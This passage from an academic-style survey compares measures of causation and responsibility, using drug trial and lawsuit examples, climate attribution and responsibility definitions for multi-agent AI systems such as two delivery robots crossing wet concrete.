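The third pair has an awkward consequence when humanity doesn't know whether an ice age is coming. Emitting greenhouse gases would prevent an ice age but would cause dangerous heating if none was coming. Either choice might be disastrous, so humanity gets full backward-looking responsibility whatever it does. In the fourth pair, Hiller and Heitzig count only risk above the lowest level available, so humanity gets no backward-looking responsibility. They think any reasonable measure must either make responsibility unavoidable in such cases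 or sometimes leave nobody responsible.

They also change the forward-looking measure in the fourth pair to count only influence that points the same way in every scenario, so that a person knows which choice would prevent the harm. The clinic example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the committee votes in secret and the result is 11–0 for closing the clinic.

| Measure, for one member who voted yes | Value |
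|---|---|
| Influence on the result, given the other votes | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/6 |
| Hiller and Heitzig, third pair: backward, forward | 1, 1 |
| Hiller and Heitzig, fourth pair: backward, forward | 1, 0 |

Before the count, the member could not rule out a 5–5 split among the others, in which case her vote would have decided the outcome. She therefore has full backward-looking responsibility in both pairs. But she could not guarantee either result, so she has no forward-looking responsibility in the fourth pair.

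Although Hiller and Heitzig define the two kinds of responsibility separately, they calculate both from how choices affect the probability of harm, without asking which event actually caused the harm. In this sense they come close to using influence both to choose actions and to assign responsibility. As a result, they can't distinguish Suzy from Billy. If neither knows whether the other is throwing, both get full responsibility for the window, whoever's stone breaks it. Someone who throws and misses by bad luck can be as responsible as someone who hits. Moore would reject this result, but opponents of moral luck would welcome it.

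The last row of the table is harder to accept, because it is strange to hold someone fully responsible afterward for a choice about which she had no forward-looking responsibility at the time. A small country could be in the same position if its emissions add to the risk of a disaster that it can neither guarantee nor prevent. Hiller and Heitzig's simplified climate example doesn't show this problem, because the third and fourth pairs give identical scores there.

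## One drug trial read by a doctor and by a court

Hiller and Heitzig turn probabilities of harm into degrees of responsibility. Courts often have to do something similar, because nobody can watch a drug act inside a patient the way the bottle's owner could watch a stone hit the bottle. The best evidence may be the death rates with and without the drug, which a doctor would also look at when deciding whether to prescribe it.

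Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, invented a lawsuit to show how a court should read trial and survey figures. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. The manufacturer cites a randomized trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A, unlike the patients in the trial, chose the drug himself, and offers a survey of people who made their own choice. Half of them took the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

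Together, the trial and the survey imply that any patient who chose the drug and died, such as Mr. A, would have lived without it, although the lower death rate among users in the survey seems to favor the manufacturer. In a group of 2,000 patients, of whom 1,000 would choose the drug and 1,000 would avoid it, the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug implies 28 deaths if nobody takes it. According to the survey, the avoiders alone account for all 28. Every chooser would therefore survive without the drug, including the two who die with it.

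The same subtraction works for treated patients. If all 2,000 took the drug, 32 would die. Two of these would be choosers, so 30 would be avoiders.

| Deaths per 1,000 | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose the drug | 0 | 2 |
| People who avoid it | 28 | 30 |
| Everyone, as in the trial | 14 | 16 |

The drug adds 2 deaths per 1,000 in both groups, as in the trial. A patient in severe pain might reasonably accept that risk, and the survey gives a doctor no reason to think the added risk is different for the kind of person who asks for the drug. But the survey changes the court's conclusion. The trial alone suggests that the drug accounts for 2 of every 16 deaths among people who take it, so the probability that Mr. A would have survived without it would be 0.125. With the survey, that probability is 1.

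### The probability of necessity

The court's figure is a probability of necessity: given that the exposure and the harm both occurred, the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure. Tian and Pearl give a lower limit for it:

(P(death) − P(death if nobody takes the drug)) / P(taking the drug and dying)

The survey supplies the probability of death and the probability of taking the drug and dying. In it, 30 of 2,000 patients died, and 2 of 2,000 took the drug and died. The trial supplies the death rate without the drug. So the lower limit is

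(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

The numerator is the difference in deaths between a world in which people choose for themselves and a world in which nobody has the drug. Avoiders fare the same in both, so the difference comes from the choosers. It equals the number of choosers who die with the drug minus the number who would die without it. So at least that many choosers die with the drug and would have lived without it.

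This argument holds even if users and non-users are not equally ill, and even if the drug saves some people. It does require that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of patient, and that a patient responds to the drug the same way whether a researcher assigned it or the patient chose it. It also requires exact death rates, because small errors can change the result greatly. If 14.5 per 1,000 untreated patients had died in the trial instead of 14, the lower limit would fall from 1 to 0.5, and at 15 it would be 0. At 13, the two studies would contradict each other, because the avoiders alone would account for more deaths than the trial allowed. With 1,000 untreated patients in the trial, chance could easily move the rate by 3 or 4 per 1,000. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, and a real court could hardly expect such certainty.

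Even a probability of necessity of 1 is not quite the same as a judgment about actual causation. The probability of necessity applies the but-for test under uncertainty, so it fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. For Assassin's poison it is 0, because Backup would have killed the victim anyway. Tian and Pearl accept that their measures are too crude for cases in which the steps between cause and effect matter. Nothing suggests a backup in Mr. A's case, so the but-for test is probably good enough.

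### Ann's headache

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks the doctor and the court are asking different kinds of question. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) says the doctor is asking about the effects of causes and the court about the causes of effects. Someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin is also asking about the effects of causes. They need to know how long the headache would be likely to last with aspirin and without it, and how much they would mind each duration. They then choose the act with the better expected result. However they measure their losses, those two predictions are all they need to know about the aspirin.

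Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, describe a large trial in which 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it. Ann is like the people in the trial, so she should take the aspirin, other things being equal. Suppose she does, and her headache goes away. To judge whether the aspirin cured her, we already know what she did and what happened. We are uncertain only about what would have happened if she hadn't taken it, which nobody can ever observe.

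The trial still helps a little. Of 100 people like Ann, 30 recover with aspirin. At most 12 of those 30 would have recovered anyway, which leaves at least 18 who owe their recovery to the aspirin. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 18/30, or 0.6. But it could be as high as 1, because the 12 who would recover without aspirin might all be people who don't recover with it. In general,

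probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/(relative risk)

where the relative risk is the rate of the outcome with the exposure divided by the rate without it, here 30/12 = 2.5.

The formula applies only if Ann is similar to the people in the trial and her decision to take aspirin is not a further clue to how she would respond. Dawid and colleagues point out that whether the second condition holds can depend on who is asking. An onlooker might infer from her taking aspirin that her headache was unusually bad, whereas Ann already knew how bad it was. If we also assume that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone, the lower limit becomes the exact value.

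The formula explains why courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for responsibility. Above 2, the probability of necessity exceeds 0.5, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) discusses benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that many people took as an appetite suppressant. In a study of over a million diabetic patients, users were about 3.1 times as likely as non-users to go into hospital with heart-valve disease. If the conditions held, the probability of necessity for a user with the disease would be at least 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68. A defendant could reasonably question the conditions, because the study made only crude adjustments for other differences between users and non-users.

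An exposure can be more likely than not to have caused a harm even when the relative risk is below 2, because the formula gives only a lower limit on that probability. The drug killed Mr. A, although the relative risk in his trial was 16/14, or about 1.14.

The range can be wide with real data. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, extend the measure to outcomes with more than two levels and apply it to a job-training program. For people who took the training and later had high incomes, the probability that they would have earned less without it could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.88. It is 0.17 if the training never lowered anyone's income level.

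Extra information can narrow the range. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) gives an example in which Ann has taken a drug and died, and the death rates are again 30% with the drug and 12% without. Suppose that half of all patients have some trait. With the trait, 60% die if they take the drug and none die otherwise. Without the trait, none die if they take the drug and 24% die otherwise. Since Ann took the drug and died, a court can infer that she had the trait and would certainly have lived without the drug. A doctor would want to test for the trait before prescribing anything.

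But better data can't always settle which comparison to make. In their paper on benfluorex, Dawid and colleagues also describe lawsuits in which governments tried to recover the health costs of smoking from tobacco companies that had failed to warn the public. The companies could argue that smokers die young and so save the health services money. Courts have usually refused to hear this defense and have instead compared the actual costs with those of an imaginary population who smoke less and are healthier but live no longer. The courts choose this population as a matter of policy. An honest warning would not have produced it, since people who smoke less also live longer.

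### One model, two calculations

Pearl also distinguishes the two kinds of question, but he uses the same mathematics for both. In a structural equation model, an outcome depends on the treatment and on background factors that vary from patient to patient. To predict what a drug would do, we set the treatment to "drug" for everyone and average over the background factors. To judge Mr. A's case, we keep only the background factors consistent with him taking the drug and dying, set the treatment to "no drug", and solve the same equations.

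Dawid objects that the background factors are usually imaginary and that we can't learn enough about them from any trial. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives an example in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing to anyone, or perhaps it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. Both models predict the same death rate for each treatment, but the drug caused none of the treated patients' deaths in the first model and all of them in the second. Dawid agrees that a court can't avoid counterfactuals, but he sees no reason to bring the untestable part of the model into a decision that doesn't use it.

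Tian and Pearl think some decisions do use it. Mr. B, a patient in the survey, has avoided the drug and survived, and is now thinking of taking it for his pain. The death rate was 0.2% among users in the survey and 1.6% among treated patients in the trial, but neither figure is his risk, because he isn't a typical member of either group. Tian and Pearl say he needs the probability of sufficiency, which here is the probability that someone who avoided the drug and survived would have died if they had taken it.

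The table of deaths gives a range for the share of survivors the drug would have killed. Of 1,000 people who avoid the drug, 972 survive and 28 die. If all 1,000 took it, 30 would die. If those 30 include the 28 who die anyway, the drug would kill only 2 of the 972 survivors, or 0.2%. If the drug would save all 28, the 30 deaths would all be among the survivors, or 3.1% of them.

This is a counterfactual about a particular kind of person, and it matters to a decision. But Hoyer (2006), in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, an open letter to Pearl, argues that people making decisions want such calculations to predict what is likely to happen if they act in a certain way, given what they have observed so far. Mr. B's observations include his own survival. Tian and Pearl themselves describe an experiment that would measure his risk directly by giving the drug to a random sample of people like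 him. Their calculation assumes that his susceptibility hasn't changed since the survey. So Mr. B can use the counterfactual in place of a prediction until somebody runs the experiment, but this doesn't show that people making decisions need a second kind of quantity.

Hoyer would also use predictions to assign responsibility. Suppose you bet a dollar of your team's money that two dice won't both land on six, and they do. The team would have won if you had bet the other way, but no sensible person would blame you. Hoyer thinks a doctor who gives an excellent drug to an unlucky patient is in the same position, and that attempted murder should count the same as murder.

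This is a version of the one-concept view, in which the concept used to choose actions is also used to assign responsibility. It suits people who reject moral luck, and it is surely right about the gambler. It is less helpful to Mr. A's family, because a manufacturer might owe them compensation even if selling the drug was a sensible decision. Someone would then have to work out whether Mr. A would have died without the drug.

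### Equal averages, different patients

Mueller and Pearl's main example is a more serious challenge to Dawid. In a trial of a new drug for a deadly disease, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they choose the drug or avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

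In a group of 1,000 men, 700 would choose the drug and 300 would avoid it. According to the trial, 490 of the 1,000 would survive if all of them took it. The survey shows 490 survivors among the choosers alone, so no avoider would survive with the drug. According to the trial, 210 would survive if none of them took it. The survey shows 210 survivors among the avoiders alone, so no chooser would survive without the drug. The drug would therefore save 490 choosers and kill 210 avoiders. The same reasoning gives a very different result for women.

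| Per 1,000 patients | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 490 | 279 |
| Killed by the drug | 210 | 0 |
| Survive either way | 0 | 210 |
| Die either way | 300 | 511 |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a 21% chance of dying because of it and must decide whether to take that risk. The trial alone could not have shown this difference.

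Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient is a man. Going by the trial, the patient has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so the doctor should treat him.

The two sides agree about the arithmetic. The share of people a drug saves, minus the share it kills, always equals the difference in survival rates. For men this is 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28, and for women it is 0.28 − 0. A doctor who gives equal weight to saving and killing can therefore decide from the trial alone. The number of people the drug kills matters separately only if killing someone counts for more than saving someone. If it counts w times as much, the value of treating is

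saved − w × killed = 0.28 − (w − 1) × killed

Dawid and Senn try a weight of 3, which a doctor who took "first, do no harm" seriously might use. (Mueller and Pearl had used 2 in an earlier argument with other numbers.) Treating a woman is still worth 0.28, but treating a man is worth 0.28 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.14. The doctor would therefore treat women but not men, and only 210 of every 1,000 men would survive, instead of the 490 who would survive with treatment. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

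A better policy than either is possible. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) points out that the analysis should take account of which treatment the patient would have chosen. In this example, men who want the drug have a 70% chance of surviving with it and no chance without it. For men who don't want it, these chances are reversed.

| Policy for 1,000 men | Survivors |
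|---|---|
| Treat nobody (killing counts three times as much as saving) | 210 |
| Treat everybody (follow the trial's average) | 490 |
| Treat only the men who want the drug | 700 |

The best policy requires only predictions, one for each treatment in each group. The men in the survey were already following it. The patient's own wishes were the marker that Mueller and Pearl hoped their figures would encourage people to look for. They had seen that a marker identifying the men at risk could raise survival to 70%.

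Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this is not a coincidence. If researchers can properly combine a trial with a survey, the data show that a drug must kill some people exactly when the data also show that it lowers survival among those who want it or among those who don't. So nobody needs counterfactuals to detect this kind of harm. However, the theorem only covers whether the data reveal any harm, not how much weight a doctor should give to harm that remains after taking the patient's wishes into account.

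Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could combine the studies in practice. People who join trials differ from people who don't, and even two trials can have different kinds of patients. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two sub-studies followed nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and patients on the same drug had different results. This objection applies to any calculation that subtracts survey results from trial results, including the one that settled Mr. A's lawsuit and the one that produced the figure of 700 survivors.

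### Whether it is worse to die of the treatment

Suppose the patient's wishes don't help and there is no marker to find. Does it still matter how many people the drug would kill?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

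They define harm as how much worse a patient fares than the patient would have fared under some default, here no treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered on their own, so its expected harm is 0.1. They subtract a penalty for harm from the ordinary expected utility. In the next table, the penalty makes killing someone count twice as much as saving someone. Treatment 3 is an invented improvement on treatment 2 that cures 85% and kills 15%.

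| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Would have lived untreated but dies | 0 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Survival rate minus harm penalty | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

A doctor who followed Dawid and Senn would be indifferent between treatments 1 and 2 and would prefer treatment 3 to both. The harm-averse doctor would always choose treatment 1, and 50 more of every 1,000 patients would die than with treatment 3. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, conclude more generally that more people will die if policy-makers adopt goals like the harm-averse doctor's.

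Suppose Mueller and Pearl's drug, with its 10% death rate, also relieves pain. They expect everyone to accept it if it has no other effect, and many people to refuse it if it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. But in both cases, a patient who can't tell which group he is in has a 10% chance of dying whether or not he takes the drug. If he refuses it, he gives up the pain relief only to change how he might die.

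People may well have such preferences. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for them, argues that they are coherent, and denies that it is a statistician's job to tell people what to value. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) likewise treats the extra weight on harm as a generalization of the standard rule. Coherence is a weak requirement, and it doesn't answer the complaint about extra deaths. But it suggests that the dispute is over values rather than how to choose. A doctor can care about harm without changing the formula for expected utility, just as Suzy could care about being the one who broke the window.

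Suzy can see whose stone broke the window, but counterfactual harm may be impossible to observe. A patient who dies after treatment 2 may leave no evidence about whether he would have recovered on his own. Sarvet and Stensrud complain that nobody could therefore check whether a policy had achieved its goal. A trial usually gives only a range for the harm, such as 0 to 21% for the men Mueller and Pearl discuss, so the doctor needs another rule for dealing with the uncertainty. Different rules can lead to different treatments.

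A doctor who especially wants to avoid killing patients might do better to care about actual causation. Treatment 2 kills 200 of every 1,000 patients, but the measure of harm counts only 100 of them, because the rest would have died of the disease. The other 100 are in the same position as Assassin's victim. If an autopsy can show whether the drug or the disease killed someone, the doctor can treat "killed by the drug" as a separate and worse outcome and predict how often each treatment leads to it, without using a counterfactual. Richens and colleagues notice that the same cases are hard for both their account of harm and accounts of actual causation, and they offer a more complicated measure that follows causal paths.

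They also show that their approach can find drug doses that are less harmful and no less effective, which anyone should welcome. And they prove that machine-learning algorithms that can't reason about counterfactuals will pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. This proof relies on their own definition of "harmful", so it won't concern someone who judges a policy only by how many patients survive.

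Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics or law requires this definition. If trials show that two treatments are equally good, a doctor who uses either has met the accepted standard of care, even if the chosen treatment kills some people who would have survived on the other. They also suggest that American malpractice law doesn't need counterfactuals. On their reading, a doctor is liable only if it was certain that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it, and both of those are predictions. The two predictions are enough only because they are certain. Under the "more likely than not" standard, predictions such as 30% and 12% give the court a range of probabilities, and the court must decide how to use that range.

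### A heatwave, a judge and a planner

Climate scientists have a similar problem, since nobody can rerun last summer without greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019), Hannart and colleagues applied the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to extreme weather. The exposure is human influence on the climate. Let p₁ be the probability of some event, such as a heatwave, in the actual climate, and p₀ its probability in a climate without human influence. If human influence never prevents the event, and nothing else confounds the comparison, then:

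- **Necessity:** (p₁ − p₀) / p₁
- **Sufficiency:** (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)
- **Both together:** p₁ − p₀

*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) uses the same three notions for long-term climate changes. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) defines them for extreme events but focuses on a related ratio that also covers events that human activity has made less likely.

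Suppose, with invented figures, that emissions have raised the yearly chance of a severe heatwave from 1% to 4%. The results depend heavily on whether we consider one summer or a century.

| Event | p₀ | p₁ | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave in one given summer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| At least one heatwave in 100 years | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

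Tian and Pearl associate necessity with lawsuits and sufficiency with policy, and *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) divides the people who govern online communities in a similar way. The same division is natural for heatwaves. A judge hearing a claim about last summer's heatwave starts from an event that happened, and would find that it probably would not have happened without the emissions. A planner looking at the next hundred years would find that emissions are almost enough to guarantee a heatwave.

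The judge's 0.75 is a lower limit. Weather is chaotic, so last summer's weather might have been completely different without emissions, and some summers that were mild might have had heatwaves. If summers in the two climates were unrelated, the chance of a heatwave last summer without emissions would have been 1%, and the probability of necessity would be 0.99.

The probability of sufficiency can be a poor guide for the planner. Suppose that emissions raise the chance of a flood from 90% to 99% in one town and from 1% to 50% in another. Sufficiency is 0.90 in the first town and 0.49 in the second. Ranking the towns by sufficiency would put the first one ahead, although emissions add only 9 percentage points to its risk and 49 to the second town's. If a flood would do equal damage in both, cutting emissions would prevent more than five times as much expected damage in the second town. The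 planner can work this out from p₀ and p₁, the two predictions that Dawid said a chooser needs. If emissions will continue regardless, the planner can decide where to build a flood wall using only p₁ for each town and an estimate of how much the wall would reduce it.

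## A team of artificial agents: assigning responsibility after a failure

In the drug trial, a doctor chose the treatment and a court assigned responsibility afterwards. Some computer scientists want one program that can do both. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, looks for a definition of responsibility that people can apply to an AI system's decisions and that the system can use to make them. If that definition includes actual causation, the system will also use actual causation when it chooses actions.

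Suppose two delivery robots reach a freshly laid concrete floor from opposite sides. Each can cross it or go round. Crossing saves time worth 5, but if even one robot crosses, somebody will have to re-lay the floor at a cost of 100. Each robot's program assigns probability 1 to the other robot crossing. Both cross at the same moment.

Let A be 1 if the first robot crosses, B be 1 if the second does, and F be 1 if the floor needs relaying. Then F = A or B, as with the two fires. If p is the probability that the other robot crosses, the causal formula gives:

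- U(cross) = 5 − 100 = −95
- U(go round) = −100p

Crossing is better whenever p is above 0.95. Both robots therefore chose correctly given their predictions, and both predictions were true. But the floor still needs re-laying, and its owner may want to know whether either robot was responsible.

### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure blame by how much an act raised the probability of the outcome. They compare the act a with an alternative a′:

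δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

The probabilities are the agent's own before acting, and "if" refers to an intervention. They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger N is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. An agent's blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest figure obtained for any alternative act.

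Each robot's δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither is blameworthy. If each had given the other a 0.9 chance of crossing, δ would have been 0.1. Going round costs 5 more than crossing, so with N = 20 each robot's blameworthiness would have been 0.1 × (20 − 5)/20 = 0.075.

A robot deciding whether to cross also uses δ. It multiplies δ by the cost of the floor to get the expected damage that crossing adds, then compares that with the 5 it would save. A robot that can choose well can therefore work out this kind of blame without learning anything about actual causation.

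Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say moral responsibility involves causation and intention as well as blameworthiness. Their test of intention is again based on choice. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if, were that thing already settled as the agent wanted, another act would have been at least as good. Each robot would still have crossed if the floor's condition had already been settled, so neither intended to ruin it. But neither would have had a reason to cross if its time had already been saved, so each intended to save time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call causation "purely retrospective" and blameworthiness "purely prospective", and expect autonomous agents to concentrate on the prospective parts.

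In a similar case, Jones votes for Smith, but it is certain that the army will install Smith anyway. They think it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for Smith's victory. By the same reasoning, Assassin would have none for the victim's death if he was certain that Backup would step in, even though he intended to kill. They add that such certainty is rarely reasonable, and that we may replace the agent's probabilities with the ones the agent should have had, so a drunk driver can't escape blame by having underestimated the risk. This replacement doesn't change the result for the robots, because an engineer who had read both programs would also have predicted that both would cross.

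Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less comfortable with the result for a group of fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each fisherman has very little blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stocks, though together they could easily have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing the blame among them, perhaps using Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. They leave the details to further research.

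### The chance of being a cause

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) starts from a case almost identical to the robots' case. Two snipers shoot a victim at the same time, and the first could not have prevented the death because the second was certain to shoot. Braham and van Hees still hold the first sniper responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death.

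For them, an agent is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

1. The agent's act was a cause of the outcome by Wright's test, meaning that it was a necessary element of a sufficient set.
2. The agent had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential.

The avoidance potential of an act measures how far it keeps the agent from being a cause. The 2009 draft counts the feasible combinations of other people's choices in which the agent would not be one. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, instead add up the probabilities of those combinations:

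avoidance potential of a = Σ P(others' choices), over the choices with which a would not be a cause

If the first robot crosses, its crossing is enough to ruin the floor, so it will be a cause whatever the second robot does, and its avoidance potential is 0. If it goes round, the second robot's crossing is enough to ruin the floor without it, so its avoidance potential is 1. Both robots are therefore responsible.

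The 2009 draft also requires the alternative to be reasonable. A driver who hands over a car at gunpoint isn't responsible for a robbery the thief then uses it in. Under this condition, everyone who helps to exhaust a common pasture is responsible if they could reasonably have kept fewer animals and so avoided being a cause. The same reasoning would apply to the fishermen, who wouldn't have to be treated as a single agent.

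Some outcomes still have nobody responsible for them. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different places. Neither could have done anything more likely to succeed, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void. They also describe fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a committee has to hire Alice, Ben or Charlie. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The votes tie, and the chair chooses Ben. A member who voted for Alice can be responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man.

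They prove that a group can't rule out both problems unless one member is a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome. The proof assumes at least three outcomes and applies to their definition of responsibility. In a team of robots, a central controller could be such a dictator. Designers who want the robots to share control have to accept that nobody will be responsible for some failures, or that different robots will be responsible for different parts of a failure.

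### Beckers's two-part test

Beckers objects that minimising the chance of being a cause can make things worse. In his example, two switches control a bomb. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another works if only switch 2 is on, and a third works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on switch 1.

| Assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
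|---|---|---|
| Turn switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both switches are on, only the third detonator works, and switch 2 contributes nothing. If only switch 1 is on, the first detonator also works, partly because switch 2 is off, so leaving switch 2 off counts as a cause. An assassin who wanted only to avoid being a cause would therefore turn switch 2 on and guarantee the explosion.

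In the story, he turns it on, his partner leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. His choice clearly caused the explosion, but he had minimised his chance of causing it, so by Braham and van Hees's definition he isn't responsible.

Beckers also rejects a definition modelled on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work, in which the agent must have caused the outcome and failed to minimise its probability. When two assassins are each certain that the other will shoot, that definition makes neither of them responsible, which he finds unacceptable. His own definition puts the outcome first and causation second. An agent who does a is responsible for an outcome if a caused it and there was an alternative a′ such that either:

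1. P(outcome if a) > P(outcome if a′), or
2. P(outcome if a) = P(outcome if a′), and P(a causes the outcome) > P(a′ causes the outcome).

The robots don't meet the first condition, because the floor was certain to need relaying. They do meet the second, because crossing was certain to be a cause and going round was certain not to be.

| Definition | What the agent failed to minimise | Two certain robots | Bombing assassin |
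|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Chance of the outcome | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Braham and van Hees | Chance of causing it | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Beckers | Chance of the outcome, then chance of causing it | Responsible | Responsible |

The second condition applies only when the two probabilities are exactly equal. If each robot had given the other a 0.999 chance of crossing, both would have been responsible under the first condition, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame would still have been tiny. Beckers therefore adds a degree of responsibility, which is the increase in the chance of the outcome plus α times any increase in the chance of causing it. For a robot that crosses, this is (1 − p) + α, where p is the chance it gave the other robot of crossing. As p approaches 1, the degree falls toward α rather than 0. The definition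 does not set the value of α.

Beckers's definition also needs an account of actual causation. Wright's test, applied along a chain of causes, would sometimes count an agent's doing nothing as a cause of the harm. Suppose two assassins target the same person, and the first assassin's bullet would kill the victim and knock him out of the path of the second's. If the first assassin holds his fire, the second bullet kills the victim, and the chain leads from the first assassin's not shooting to the death. Beckers excludes such cases by requiring an alternative act that would not have caused the outcome along the same route or a shortened version of it. Shooting would have caused the death by a shortened version of this route, so holding fire isn't a cause.

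Beckers avoids Halpern's modified definition because of a variation on the prisoner case. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner only because B didn't. The modified definition makes A's loading part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired the gun that A loaded. Beckers's test excludes the loading. But unlike the view he had defended with Vennekens, the test counts a preempting act such as Assassin's poisoning as a cause. If Assassin was certain that Backup would act, Assassin is therefore responsible for the death on Beckers's definition but blameless on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

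### Whether a robot should care about being a cause

Beckers suggests building AI systems that try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. Braham and van Hees think that someone responsible for a bad outcome should have chosen the alternative with the higher avoidance potential. Both proposals return actual causation to the agent's deliberation. A robot that followed either proposal would go round the floor even when it was certain that the other robot would cross, and so would give up the 5.

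A designer could include this preference in the value of the outcome, as with Suzy's dread of being the one who broke the window, for example by subtracting 10 from any outcome in which the robot helps to ruin the floor. Crossing is then worth −105 and going round −100. But a penalty of this size would sometimes lead the robot to accept a slightly higher risk to the floor to avoid being a cause. Beckers's definition never favours accepting a higher risk for that reason, because the chance of causing the outcome matters only as a tie-breaker.

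If the other robot does cross, the preference for going round only wastes time. The preference is more useful when both robots have it, because both then go round and the floor stays intact, even though each predicted that the other would cross.

A designer who controls both robots can get this result without actual causation. Programming both to cross gives a total of −100 + 5 + 5 = −90, and programming both to go round gives 0. The designer's choice affects whether the floor survives, even though neither robot's choice alone does. This is also why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could treat the fishermen as one agent. But if the robots belong to different companies, no single designer makes this choice, and a dislike of causing damage in the robots might protect the floor when good predictions would not.

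### Agents that act in turn

The robots each acted once, at the same time. In a longer task, agents may act many times, and each may see only part of what is happening. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that existing definitions of actual causation go wrong in such settings because they ignore what each agent knew when it acted. The model named in the title is a standard one for agents who act in a series of steps with partial information. Each agent in it has an information state, which contains everything its policy uses to pick the next action.

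In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone wouldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would have used his second chance. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test therefore contains both the poisoning and his later decision not to poison. It would be odd to call that decision part of the cause of death.

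In the second example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. He chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under Halpern's modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the death, since the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected.

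The definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose handles both examples in three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of actions that somebody would have had to change, or hold in place, to prevent the outcome.
2. Imagine the situation in which these actions are set that way, and check what each agent would have known at each step.
3. Count an action as part of the cause if its agent's information would have been the same as it actually was. If the information would have been different, treat the action as part of the background needed for the test.

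In the first example, the assassin would have had different information at the second chance because the water would have been clean, so only the first action is a cause. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the smallest set doesn't include the bodyguard's action.

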